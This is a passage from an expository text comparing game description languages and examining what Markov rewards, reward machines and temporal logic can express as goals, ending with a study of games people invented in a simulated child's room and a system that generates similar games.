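  (rules
    // a move puts a piece on any empty square
    (play (move Add (to (sites Empty))))
    // three in a row wins for whoever made it
    (end (if (is Line 3) (result Mover Win)))
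  )
)
```

Without the comments, the Ludii version has 12 lines, three of which contain only brackets, against 26 in GDL. Piette and colleagues measured length in tokens, the separate words and symbols of a description:

| Game | GDL | Regular Boardgames | Ludii |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 381 | 101 | 24 |
| Connect 4 | 751 | 155 | 29 |
| English draughts | 1,282 | 263 | 161 |
| Chess | 4,392 | 641 | 548 |

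These counts depend partly on the author's style and on what the file includes. For instance, Ludii files are often longer because they contain options for several variants of a game. The counts also exclude the Java code that defines Ludii's vocabulary, which Miernik and colleagues put at a few thousand keywords.

A small vocabulary can also make a game slow to run. In tests by Piette and colleagues, a GDL interpreter took about 17 seconds to play one random game of chess, while the compiled version of Regular Boardgames played about 700 such games a second.

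### Decisions inside the built-in concepts

Most of the GDL program deals with matters that Ludii handles by default. The Ludii file has no rules for taking turns or keeping marks on the board, so an author cannot make a mark disappear by forgetting a persistence rule. It doesn't mention draws either. When the board is full, both players have to pass, and Ludii declares a draw after a full round of forced passes.

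These defaults suit tic-tac-toe, but someone who reads only the file cannot know they exist. The word `Line` is also ambiguous. In Gomoku, where players try to get five in a row, some versions count a row of six as a win and others don't, so an author who uses a built-in "line of five" has to find out which version its designers chose.

Built-in concepts make a game easy to change, but sometimes a change is less simple than it looks. To enlarge the Ludii board to four by four, an author only has to change `square 3` to `square 4`. Three in a row would still win, however, because `Line 3` sets the winning length separately.

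Regular Boardgames has a middle-sized vocabulary. Boards, pieces and arithmetic are built in, but an author assembles moves from small steps. Kowalski and colleagues write one of the white knight's moves in chess as follows:

`{wKnight} [empty] left up up {empty} [wKnight] -> black`

Curly brackets check what is on the current square, and square brackets put something there. The line checks for a white knight, empties its square, moves one square left and two up, checks that the new square is empty, places the knight there and passes the turn to Black. A full set of rules combines such sequences into a regular expression, a pattern that allows for alternatives and repetition.

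In *An Empirical Evaluation of Two General Game Systems*, Piette, Stephenson and colleagues (2019) compare descriptions of Amazons, a game whose pieces move like chess queens. The Regular Boardgames file spells out the queen's movement in all eight directions, while the Ludii file uses the word `slide`. Piette and colleagues consider the Ludii version clearer because it hides details that are hard to read. That is probably right for a player or game designer, but someone checking for specification errors may need those details.

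Languages also differ in how they handle a player who has no legal move. Regular Boardgames ends the game, while Ludii makes the player pass unless the ending rules state otherwise. In GDL, a description that allows this situation is not well-formed. Translating a game rule by rule from one language to another can therefore change the game even if every rule is translated correctly.

The Video Game Description Language (VGDL) is designed for arcade games. A game's designer lists the kinds of object, what happens when two of them collide, and the conditions for winning or losing. *Towards a Video Game Description Language* (Ebner, Levine and colleagues) gives a version of Space Invaders in 26 lines. It is this short partly because VGDL has ready-made types such as `FlakAvatar`, which supplies the controls and movement limits of the player's cannon.

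A VGDL author could state the core of a tidying game in two lines, one for a collision and one for the ending:

```
ball bin > killSprite
SpriteCounter stype=ball limit=0 win=True
```

The first line removes a ball when it touches the bin, and the second ends the game with a win when no balls are left. These lines are easy to read and much shorter than the GDL version. But touching the outside of the bin now counts as being in it, and a ball can never come out. If a later author adds a fire that destroys balls, burning them all will also win the game.

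Defaults can also hide omissions. In Ebner and colleagues' table of collisions for Space Invaders, a player's missile and an enemy's missile destroy each other. Their program, which they describe as a work in progress, has no rule for this collision. VGDL ignores any collision without a rule, so the missiles pass through each other.

The order in which a VGDL rule names objects affects its meaning. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 118 VGDL games and translates the rules into English for them. It translates the example `avatar key > killSprite` to mean that the key disappears and the avatar obtains it. In the Space Invaders program, however, `killSprite` removes the object named first, so the player dies under the rule `avatar bomb > killSprite`. By that convention, touching the key would kill the avatar. In either reading, the avatar doesn't obtain the key,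 because `killSprite` only removes an object.

Errors can survive in well-tested systems too. To compare the speed of several languages, Miernik and colleagues tried to match the rules of the same games in different systems. They found that Ludii's Backgammon sometimes ends a move too early, and that in its version of the Mill Game (nine men's morris), a player with three pieces left cannot capture by forming a mill.

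The Regular Games system keeps game vocabulary out of its core language, which has only named symbols and a network of steps, with no boards, arithmetic or other game concepts. Game authors can write in a more convenient language, or use a Python library that describes certain board games in a few lines, and the system translates the result into the core. It shows the program after each stage of the translation, so an author unsure what a word means can look at the steps it produces.

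## What a reward number can and cannot say about a goal

An author of game rules must assign a number to every outcome, and the universality theorems do not show how to choose it. Reinforcement learning usually restricts these numbers to *Markov rewards*, which depend only on the current state and action. Many researchers assume that such rewards are enough to express a goal. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* (2004) holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single-number reward.

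Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, put this assumption to a mathematical test. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind, and a learner, Bob, who will maximise any reward she writes. Alice's task exists before the reward does, so it makes sense to ask whether any reward conveys it. They define a task in three ways:

- A *set of acceptable policies*: Alice divides all policies into good and bad.
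- An *ordering of policies*: she ranks them, and may leave some pairs unranked.
- An *ordering of trajectories*: she ranks records of play of a fixed length. For example, she might put reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps above everything else.

A reward expresses the task if its totals agree with Alice's division or ranking. A policy's total is its *value* V, the expected sum of rewards from the start. Most learners also apply a *discount*, a factor γ below 1 that makes a reward count for less the later it comes.

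If Alice wants one particular policy and has no opinion about the others, there is always a reward that expresses her goal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that she can give Bob +1 whenever he does what that policy would do and −1 otherwise. But Abel and colleagues prove that under each of their three richer definitions of a task, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

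### Two balls in different bins

Suppose a robot receives a red ball and then a blue one, and drops each into bin a or bin b. Its owner wants the balls in different bins and does not care which goes where. The state records only which ball the robot is holding. The robot receives the blue ball next whichever bin it chose for the red one, so its action has no effect on the next state.

Let ab be the policy of dropping the red ball in a and the blue ball in b, and name the other three policies in the same way. The owner wants ab and ba, and rejects aa and bb. A Markov reward for this game is just four numbers, and each policy collects two of them:

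V(ab) = R(red, a) + R(blue, b)
V(ba) = R(red, b) + R(blue, a)
V(aa) = R(red, a) + R(blue, a)
V(bb) = R(red, b) + R(blue, b)

The first two lines contain the same four numbers as the last two. Therefore:

V(ab) + V(ba) = V(aa) + V(bb)

If both wanted policies had higher values than both unwanted ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The sides are equal, so no Markov reward expresses the wish. Discounting or a longer supply of balls would not change this, because the red terms would all be multiplied by one constant and the blue terms by another, and the sides would stay equal.

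The designer could settle for one of the wanted policies. A reward of 1 for red in a and 1 for blue in b gives ab 2 points, aa and bb 1 point each, and ba nothing. A perfect learner would satisfy the owner. But ba comes last, although the owner likes it just as much as ab, and a learner that has not yet found ab would abandon ba to put both balls in the same bin. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, judge rewards by the whole ranking because it is often impossible to find the best policy in complex environments.

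In some environments, every task can be expressed by a reward. For example, in a world with one state and two actions, every set of acceptable policies has a reward that expresses it. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate the theorem as if it held for every finite environment, which is too strong.

### Finding a reward, or showing that there is none

For a known, finite environment, Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It first computes how often each relevant policy can be expected to take each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies multiplied by the rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm requires every good policy to beat every bad one by at least a margin ε. It then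 searches for a positive ε using linear programming, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, and returns the reward if it finds one. For the two bins, the constraints include V(ab) ≥ V(aa) + ε and V(ba) ≥ V(bb) + ε. Adding them gives ε ≤ 0, so no suitable reward exists.

When Alice supplies a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm compares them only with bad policies that differ from a good one in a single state. This is enough because a learner can get from any policy to a best one by changing the action in one state at a time, without lowering the policy's value at any step. The same fact explains why no reward can express the two-bin wish, even in worlds where actions affect the next state, because a learner changing one action at a time can get from ab to ba only through aa or bb.

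The running time is polynomial in the size of the input, but the input can be very large. With ten states and four actions, Alice already has more than a million deterministic policies to sort. The polynomial running time also requires that rewards can take any value. If they have to come from a fixed finite list, such as 0 and 1, the problem is NP-hard, and no known method solves every case in polynomial time.

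Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on 200 randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that could express them. The share with such a reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses similar geometry to infer a reward from a person's answers. The designer chooses measurable features of behaviour, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The person says which of two trajectories is better, and each answer rules out some of the possible weights. A method like this could learn the two-bin wish only if the designer had included "balls in different bins" as a feature.

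### Adding memory

Once the robot holds the blue ball, the state contains no record of the red one. A *reward machine* supplies that record. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte and Klassen, 2020) describes it as a finite-state machine that specifies a reward and gives the learner access to the reward's structure.

The formal definition, in the compact form that *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses, starts with a set P of event labels. A labelling function L looks at each step of play (s, a, s′) and returns the labels that apply to it. The machine is a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, in which:

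- U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one;
- δᵤ : U × 2ᴾ → U gives the next machine state, from the current one and the labels that have just applied;
- δᵣ : U × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward, from the same information.

For the two bins, let the label `a` mean that a ball has landed in bin a, and `b` that one has landed in bin b. Four machine states are enough.

| Machine state | Label | Next machine state | Reward |
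|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (no ball yet) | `a` | uₐ | 0 |
| u₀ (no ball yet) | `b` | u_b | 0 |
| uₐ (first ball in a) | `a` | end | 0 |
| uₐ (first ball in a) | `b` | end | 1 |
| u_b (first ball in b) | `a` | end | 1 |
| u_b (first ball in b) | `b` | end | 0 |

If neither label applies, the machine stays in its current state and gives no reward. Now ab and ba receive a reward of 1, and aa and bb receive 0.

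A learner that sees only the ball in its hand would find that dropping the blue ball in b is sometimes rewarded and sometimes not. If it also sees the machine's state, the reward is Markov again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes a reward machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov, so that standard learning algorithms work.

The machine can give the wrong reward if its labels are wrong. Suppose the labelling function records a landing whenever a ball touches the inside of a bin. A red ball that bounces out of bin a and into bin b then produces `a` followed by `b`, and the machine gives a reward of 1 before the blue ball arrives. The transition table is as the author intended, and the error is in the code that detects events. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) replaces separate labels with formulas on the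 transitions. This makes the conditions easier to inspect, although an author can still write the wrong formula.

A finite machine also has finite memory, so it cannot check that two bins contain the same number of balls if that number has no limit. It would need a separate state for every possible difference. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) proposes machines that can count.

In a GDL game, the author can keep the same record as facts in the state:

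```
next(red(X)) :- does(robot, drop(X)) & true(holding(red))
next(red(X)) :- true(red(X))
next(blue(X)) :- does(robot, drop(X)) & true(holding(blue))

goal(robot, 100) :- true(red(X)) & true(blue(Y)) & distinct(X, Y)
```

The payoff still depends only on the current state, as GDL requires, but the state now includes where the red ball went. Abel and colleagues ask what rewards can express when the states are fixed. A game's author chooses the states, so their theorem does not rule out this game. It does mean that the author must notice which part of the history matters and keep it in the state, here with the persistence rule in the second line.

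### Goals in temporal logic

A goal in linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formula that is true or false of a whole infinite trajectory. LTL's main operators are "eventually" (◇), "always" (□), "until" (U) and "next" (○).

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ◇ inBin | The ball is in the bin at some moment |
| □ upright | The bin never falls over |
| held U inBin | The robot holds the ball until it is in the bin, so a throw does not count |
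| ◇□ inBin | From some moment on, the ball stays in the bin |
| □◇ inBin | However late it gets, the ball will be in the bin again |

The formulas □◇ inBin and ◇□ inBin are easy to confuse. A robot that keeps dropping the ball in the bin and lifting it out forever satisfies the first, which requires the ball to be in the bin infinitely often, but not the second, which requires the ball to eventually stay there. The two-bin goal also has a short formula: (redInA ∧ ○ blueInB) ∨ (redInB ∧ ○ blueInA).

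When a goal is written as a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL), a policy's value is the probability that the formula comes true, so the person writing the goal has no numbers to choose. However, each trajectory can only succeed or fail. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that in a deterministic environment, LTL cannot strictly rank even three deterministic policies. It therefore cannot express "put the ball in the bin, and the sooner the better".

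Learning from such goals is also hard. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that only formulas whose truth is settled within a fixed number of steps allow a learner to be confident, after a limited number of interactions with an unknown environment, that its policy is probably close to the best.

To see why, suppose the goal is □ upright and the robot can pass the bin by two routes, one that never knocks it over and one that does so once in a million passes. Over an endless run, the first route has a value of 1 and the second a value of 0. A thousand trials will probably show no difference between them, and however many trials the designer plans, a still rarer accident could go unnoticed. If the run lasts only 600 passes, the second route has a value of about 0.9994, so choosing it by mistake lowers the value by only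 about 0.0006. A step counter like the one in the ball game limits the run in this way. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a positive learnability result for goals where a long enough beginning of a run determines the score to any desired precision.

### The case for a single number

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) treats a goal as a preference between prospects, which are probability distributions over finite histories of play. It gives five axioms that this preference must satisfy for a Markov reward to express the goal. The first four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of utility, and the fifth is new.

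| Axiom | Requirement | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other | Tidiness and a child's fun both matter, but nobody can compare them |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better | A limit on average breakages |
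| Continuity | If B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | No number of binned balls justifies any risk of injury |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step t before two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1 | The two-bin wish |

A preference satisfies all five if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ for which the utility u of a history obeys

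u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t · h is the step t followed by the history h. The discount may differ from step to step. Bowling and colleagues have also formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The two-bin wish breaks only the fifth axiom. The owner prefers blue in b if red went in a, but blue in a if red went in b. Changing the first step therefore reverses the preference, which multiplying by a nonnegative factor cannot do.

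If a goal satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. The designer can set the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The fifth axiom is therefore needed only when the reward has no memory, and a reward program that reads whole trajectories can do without it. Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that such a reward may be impossible to compute in practice.

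Bowling and colleagues' case for scalar reward holds only for goals that satisfy their axioms. Anyone who says that scalar reward cannot express a goal has to name an axiom the goal breaks and be willing to defend breaking it. Bowling and colleagues do not accept people's inconsistent choices as a counterexample, because they distinguish a goal from the way people pursue it.

Completeness is open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a scalar reward rules out goals that nobody can compare or measure on a common scale. Constrained goals, which Bowling and colleagues discuss, can violate independence. Suppose a robot should bin as many balls as possible while breaking, on average, at most one vase in every two attempts. Policy A bins 3 balls and breaks nothing. Policy B bins 10 but always breaks a vase, which exceeds the limit, so A is better. Now suppose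 that half of all attempts are cancelled whichever policy the robot uses. A averages 1.5 balls, while B averages 5 balls and half a vase, which is within the limit, so B is better. This reversal is absurd to someone who minds each broken vase, but reasonable for a company with a yearly budget for breakages.

### Goals that no score for a single attempt can express

Adding memory does not let a reward program express a goal that violates independence. Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and proved that some threshold goals cannot be expressed by scoring whole trajectories. Suppose the owner wants the ball in the bin in at least 90% of attempts and attaches no value to doing better. If a success scores more than a failure, a 95% success rate earns a higher average score than 90%, although the owner values them equally. If it does not, a 90% rate earns no more than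 50%, although the owner prefers 90%. The conflict arises because a reward program scores each attempt separately, while the owner's goal depends on the success rate across attempts.

Skalse and Abate identify three kinds of goal that Markov rewards mostly cannot express. Memory helps with some of them.

A Markov reward can combine objectives only as a weighted sum. Suppose a robot has ten turns, tidies one of two rooms on each, and should make the lower of the two rooms' average turns as high as possible. Always choosing the same room gives one room 10 turns and the other 0. Tossing a coin on every turn is better because it gives each room an average of 5. But under any reward for tidying a room, the coin-tossing policy's average reward is exactly halfway between those of the two single-room policies, so it cannot beat both. A program with memory could reward the smaller of the two totals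 at the end of each attempt, but that is a different goal. A robot that tosses one coin at the start and then stays in one room still gives each room an average of 5 turns, yet this program would give it no reward. The program suits an owner who wants both rooms tidied every day, but for an owner who only wants fairness over the year, no such program exists.

We can choose whether to apply the independence axiom to a robot's own coin tosses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies it only to chance in the environment, and on that reading a bonus for acting randomly follows from the axioms instead of violating them.

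Skalse and Abate illustrate risk aversion with a preference for a certain 5 points over an even chance of 11 or nothing. Economists would model this with a curved function of the total, such as its square root, which values the certain 5 points at √5, about 2.24, and the gamble at half of √11, about 1.66. Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward on the original states can reproduce such a curve for all trajectories, at least when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more. Adding the running total to the state removes this obstacle, because each new point can then add less reward than the last.

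Adding memory does not let a reward fully express a penalty on variance. Suppose a policy's value is its average score minus four times the variance. A certain 0 is worth 0 and a certain 1 is worth 1, but an even chance of either is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.25 = −0.5, less than both. No reward for single attempts can reproduce this ranking, because the average reward for the even chance would lie between the rewards for 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues add memory in one example with a variance penalty, which recovers the best policy but not the whole ranking.

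These results bear on a dispute from 2021. David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton argued that reward is enough to account for intelligence, and that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives and risk-averse utilities. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argued in reply for rewards with several components. Silver and his co-authors were right about weighted combinations, but many multi-objective goals are not weighted combinations, and their claim about risk holds only if the state includes enough memory.

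Skalse and Abate call a task *modal* if it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. Their example is "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". Suppose a robot goes through a hatch, puts the ball in a bin on the other side and stays there. Whether it has obeyed the instruction depends on whether the hatch also opens from that side. The trajectory is the same either way, so a program that reads only the trajectory must give the same score in both cases.

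In any single known environment, an ordinary reward can express the task, because the designer can list the states from which there is no way back and penalise entering them. A single reward works in every environment only if the task does not really depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate object that making the list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, which a reinforcement learner is supposed to do without. A game's author has that knowledge because they wrote all the moves, so they can put the list into the payoff rules. But if they later replace the one-way hatch with an ordinary door, they must remember to change the list too.

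## Games that people invent, written as scoring programs

Davidson and colleagues collected goals that ordinary people made up and wrote each one as a reward program. Theorems about rewards, by contrast, often rely on goals chosen because they cause problems. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, after a 2024 preprint.

### Inventing a game in a child's room

Participants recruited online explored a room in AI2-THOR, a three-dimensional simulator. The room looked like a child's bedroom, with balls, blocks, a bin, a bed and ordinary things such as a laptop. It came in three versions with the same structure but different numbers of toys and objects. After a tutorial, participants could move things around and reset the room as often as they liked.

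Participants had to invent a one-player game that had a scoring system and needed no space or objects beyond what they saw in the room. They described it in three text boxes, one for preparing the room (which they could leave empty), one for how to play and one for how to score. To make them imagine playing, the researchers also asked how difficult the game would be and how many points they expected to get. Participants could then try their game and revise the description. They took 44 minutes on average.

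Davidson and colleagues left out eight games that broke the constraints, six duplicates, six games that were unclear or underspecified, and two that were too complex. One of the complex games referred to the simulator's own controls, and the other described several games or levels at once. The researchers translated all 98 games in the final dataset into programs, but this is less impressive because they had already removed games that were too vague or complicated to translate.

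They also kept 382 play traces, which record what participants did in the room. A new trace began at each stage of the experiment and after each reset, so the traces include idle exploration as well as attempts at the invented games.

### A language for events in a room

Davidson and colleagues first tried to write the games in an existing planning language, PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language). Participants kept describing things PDDL could not express, so the researchers alternated between translating games and extending the language. A program in the extended language has up to four sections.

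| Section | What it contains | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | How to prepare the room, such as putting the bin near the rug | No |
| Preferences | Events or arrangements to look for during play | Yes |
| Terminal conditions | When the game ends | No |
| Scoring | How to turn the number of times each preference occurred into a score | Yes |

This language takes the easily misread term "preference" from PDDL. A preference is a pattern that the interpreter looks for in a trace. The scoring section determines whether the player should want that pattern to occur.

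A few operators describe when something has to be true.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `once` | The condition is true in a single state |
| `hold` | The condition stays true for one or more states in a row |
| `hold-while` | As `hold`, and something else also happens during that time |
| `then` | The listed steps occur one after another |
| `at-end` | The condition is true in the final state |

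Tidying and building games mostly need `at-end`. For example, one participant's game gave a point for every object on the bed when the game ended, not counting pillows. Throwing games need `then`, because a throw has a beginning, a middle and an end.

### A ball that comes back

One participant's game was to throw a ball so that it hits the wall and bounces back. This is the core of its program, with simplified names:

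```
(preference wallThrow
  (exists (?ball - ball ?wall - wall)
    (then
      (once (agent_holds ?ball))
      (hold-while
        (and (not (agent_holds ?ball)) (in_motion ?ball))
        (touch ?wall ?ball))
      (once (or (agent_holds ?ball) (touch agent ?ball))))))

(:scoring (count wallThrow))
```

Names with a question mark are variables, so any ball and any wall will do. The interpreter turns the program into a state machine, much like a reward machine. A successful throw looks like this:

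| What happens in the trace | What the interpreter finds |
|---|---|
| The player holds a ball | The first `once` |
| The ball leaves the player's hand | The start of `hold-while` |
| The ball touches the wall | The touch that `hold-while` requires |
| The ball flies back | `hold-while` continues |
| The player catches the ball | The last `once`, so the count rises by 1 |

If the ball stops on the floor halfway back, it is no longer moving and nobody is holding it, so the sequence breaks and the throw scores no points.

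The language has no separate word for throwing, so a throw is written as a ball that was in the player's hand and is now moving on its own. Under these rules, a player could score a point by standing against the wall and dropping the ball so that it brushes the wall and lands on their foot.

Two preferences from other games, `throwInBin` and `ballDroppedInBin`, have the same problem. In both, the player holds a ball, the ball moves freely and it comes to rest in the bin. The only difference is that the player starts on the rug in one and next to the bin in the other. When Davidson and colleagues had GPT-4 translate `ballDroppedInBin` into plain English, it wrote that the player "throws the ball".

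The preprint gives the wall game in four forms: a short description, simplified code, the full program and a machine translation back into English. The simplified code wrongly ends with the ball landing in a bin, which is how a different game in the paper ends.

### Common patterns and one-off patterns

Writing the games as programs let Davidson and colleagues count their parts. They defined a structure as an operator together with the condition inside it, ignoring which objects are involved, so holding a ball and holding a block are the same structure. The 98 games contain 126 different structures, and the five most common account for 47.5% of all uses. The most common, with 62 uses, is an object moving while nobody holds it. The top three together make up a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin.

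Half of the structures (63) occur only once. In one game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, and the game's program uses two structures that no other game uses. A menu of ready-made goals would cover many of the games but miss the details that make the rest distinctive. One-off structures account for about 12% of all uses, so a new participant's game might well need a structure not yet in the dataset.

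Participants also relied on common sense that the language does not enforce. They threw balls and stacked blocks. A few threw blocks, but nobody tried to stack balls or proposed throwing the laptop. One participant specified that a beach ball should land *on* the bin because it does not fit inside. The grammar would also allow a program that requires the beach ball to be *in* the bin, or the bin to be in the ball.

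### Checking the translations

Davidson and colleagues translated the games into programs by hand. They acknowledge that this can be arbitrary, since a vague description may fit several programs. To check the translations, they ran the participants' traces through the interpreter.

The 98 programs have 249 components, counting both setup conditions and preferences. Participants satisfied 226 of them at least once. The researchers judged 11 of the other 23 to be very hard but possible, and the interpreter did not support the remaining 12.

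The researchers then checked each participant's play against the game that participant had invented. Of the 98 participants, 86 satisfied at least one component of their game and 56 satisfied all of them. The check cannot show why the other 42 fell short. They may have tried and failed, or not tried very hard, since nobody paid them extra to play. The interpreter may also have missed what they did, or the program may have been wrong.

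The check is also much better at finding programs that are too strict than ones that are too lenient. Suppose the translator of the wall game had left out the wall. Anyone who bounced a ball off the wall and caught it would still satisfy the program, so the program would pass the check. But tossing the ball in the air and catching it would score too. To catch this mistake, the researchers would need an attempt that the participant considered worthless but the program gave points.

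Davidson and colleagues left a few rare conditions out of their interpreter because they were complicated to detect. In those cases, they preferred to miss an event that happened rather than count one that did not. This is cautious when events earn points, but some participants' games also subtract points. One game takes off 10 points whenever a tower falls while the player is building it, so if the interpreter misses a fall, the player's score is too high. A cautious interpreter would have to treat rewards and penalties differently.

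### Generating new games

Davidson and colleagues also built the Goal Program Generator, a system that invents games. It searches for programs that score highly on a fitness function, which estimates how human-like a program is.

The fitness of a game g is a weighted sum, f(g) = θ · φ(g), where φ(g) is a list of 89 features of the program, each scaled between 0 and 1, and θ contains a weight for each feature. Some features measure the program's size, and others detect useless code, such as variables that are defined but never used. Two features estimate whether the game is physically possible by checking how many of its conditions at least one participant met in the 382 traces.

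To learn the weights, the researchers needed bad games to compare with the good ones. They took each of the 98 real games, deleted a random part and let the grammar grow a random replacement. Doing this 1,024 times per game gave 100,352 corrupted games, most of them grammatical but odd. Training then minimised this loss, in which g⁺ is a real game and g₁⁻, …, g_K⁻ are corrupted ones:

L = −log [ exp f(g⁺) / ( exp f(g⁺) + Σₖ exp f(gₖ⁻) ) ]

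The fraction, known as a softmax, is close to 1 when the real game scores far above all the corrupted ones. If the real game and 1,024 corrupted games all score the same, the loss is about 6.9. If the real game scores 10 higher than each of the others, the loss is about 0.05, and widening the gap further barely reduces it. Training therefore concentrates on corrupted games that score nearly as well as real ones.

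The resulting fitness function measures how well a program can be told apart from randomly damaged ones, which is related to how human-like the program is but not the same. Plain ball-throwing games, the most common kind in the dataset, score highest.

The researchers used MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best game of each kind, because a search that only maximised fitness might produce the same throwing game over and over. Its archive has 2,000 cells. A game's cell depends on how many preferences it has, which of nine typical preferences they resemble, and whether it has a setup section. At each step, the algorithm picks a game from the archive and changes it at random or combines it with another game. It keeps the new game if that game's cell is empty or holds a game with lower fitness.

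The search started from random programs, not participants' games, and tried about six million candidates. It filled every cell, while drawing the same number of programs at random from the grammar filled only 251. Half of the 2,000 games had a higher fitness than the median human game, but the search maximises fitness, so this mostly shows that the search works.

A better test of the games is whether people can play them. In 1,515 of the 2,000 games, at least one participant had already satisfied each component in some trace. Without the two features for physical possibility, this number fell to 584.

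### Different code, same game

To sort games into cells, Davidson and colleagues had to define when two preferences are similar. They first tried edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one piece of code into another. They wanted a variety of games, but found that the search could easily exploit this measure by producing preferences that looked very different as code and meant almost the same thing. They replaced edit distance with a short list of yes-or-no features, such as whether a preference involves balls or checks that one thing is in another.

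A similar problem remains in the published games. The search rejects a new game if two of its preferences are the same. But one generated game has two preferences that both detect a dodgeball throw and differ only in a variable name and the order of two conditions joined by "and". The score adds both counts, so every throw earns two points, while the game's English description gives one point per throw.

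### How people rated the games

One hundred new participants rated the games without knowing where they came from. The researchers chose 30 real games, 30 "matched" games that the generator had produced for the same cells, and 30 "unmatched" games from cells that contain no human game. They collected 892 evaluations, each with seven ratings from 1 to 5. These are the averages for five of the questions:

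| | Real | Matched | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Fun to watch | 2.39 | 2.31 | 2.02 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

In the main statistical analysis, real and matched games did not differ significantly on any of the seven questions. Unmatched games scored significantly lower than both on being understandable, fun to play, fun to watch and human-like. The matched games were not just copies of the real ones, since only 7 of the 30 pairs shared more than half of the traces that satisfied some part of either game.

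Davidson and colleagues describe the matched games as indistinguishable from human ones, which slightly overstates the evidence. Raters' agreement about human-likeness was only 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With ratings this noisy, a modest difference could easily go unnoticed. The comparison with unmatched games may also make the generator look better than it is, because the researchers dropped the ten lowest-fitness games from an original forty.

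Games with higher fitness were rated as more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. One participant's game, which gave a point for each dodgeball thrown into the bin, tied for the highest fitness of any human game, but it was also one of the four human games whose human-likeness ratings fell furthest below what the statistical model predicted.

Raters read descriptions that GPT-4 had helped to produce from the code, for both real and generated games. They never saw the programs or the participants' own words. This made the comparison fairer, but the descriptions do not always match the programs. In one generated game, the program counts every throw that comes to rest on the top shelf, while the description gives a point for each dodgeball on the shelf at the end of the game. With one ball, a player could score many times under the program but only once under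 the description.

### Losing points for golf balls

In one unmatched game, players put a bin near the north wall, throw golf balls so that they stop in it, and stack cube blocks on other blocks. The score is the number of correct stacks minus four times the number of golf balls in the bin. A player who builds one correct stack and lands three golf balls in the bin gets −11. A player who builds the stack and ignores the golf balls gets 1, and one who does nothing gets 0.

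The contradiction is in the English description, where the instruction is to throw golf balls "aiming" for the bin. The program's preference only detects golf balls landing in the bin, and its scoring rule multiplies their number by −4. GPT-4 probably treated the preference as something to achieve, which is what the word "preference" suggests. On its own, the program describes a consistent but pointless game, in which the player sets up a bin and then does best by keeping golf balls out of it.

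Negative scores can be legitimate. One participant's game gives a point for each ball thrown into the bin and subtracts a fifth of a point for each throw. The penalty discourages wild throwing, since four hits earn 3 points if they take five throws but nothing if they take twenty.

The golf-ball game does not quite fit the definition of a specification error, because a random search produced it and there was no intention for the program to differ from. If a person had written the description first and then this same program, the minus sign would clearly be an error. One of the 89 features detects games in which no behaviour can earn a positive score, but it does not flag this one, because stacking blocks earns points.

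The game also has higher fitness than at least one participant's game. Davidson and colleagues present it as a novel goal but object that the golf balls and the blocks do not belong together. In the supplement, they do point out a reversed score in another generated game, which gives a point for each dodgeball thrown and takes off three if it lands in the dog's bed. They call this a failure mode because participants tended to do the opposite, although someone whose dog is asleep in the bed might want the game scored that way.

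### Asking people for their scores

Davidson, Todd and colleagues used a simpler game in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (2025) and asked participants to say more about what they meant. The game resembles Angry Birds. The player chooses the angle and power of a single shot, which sends a ball through a two-dimensional scene with bins, conveyor belts, portals and other objects. Each participant invented goals for up to five levels, and the final dataset contains 394 goals.

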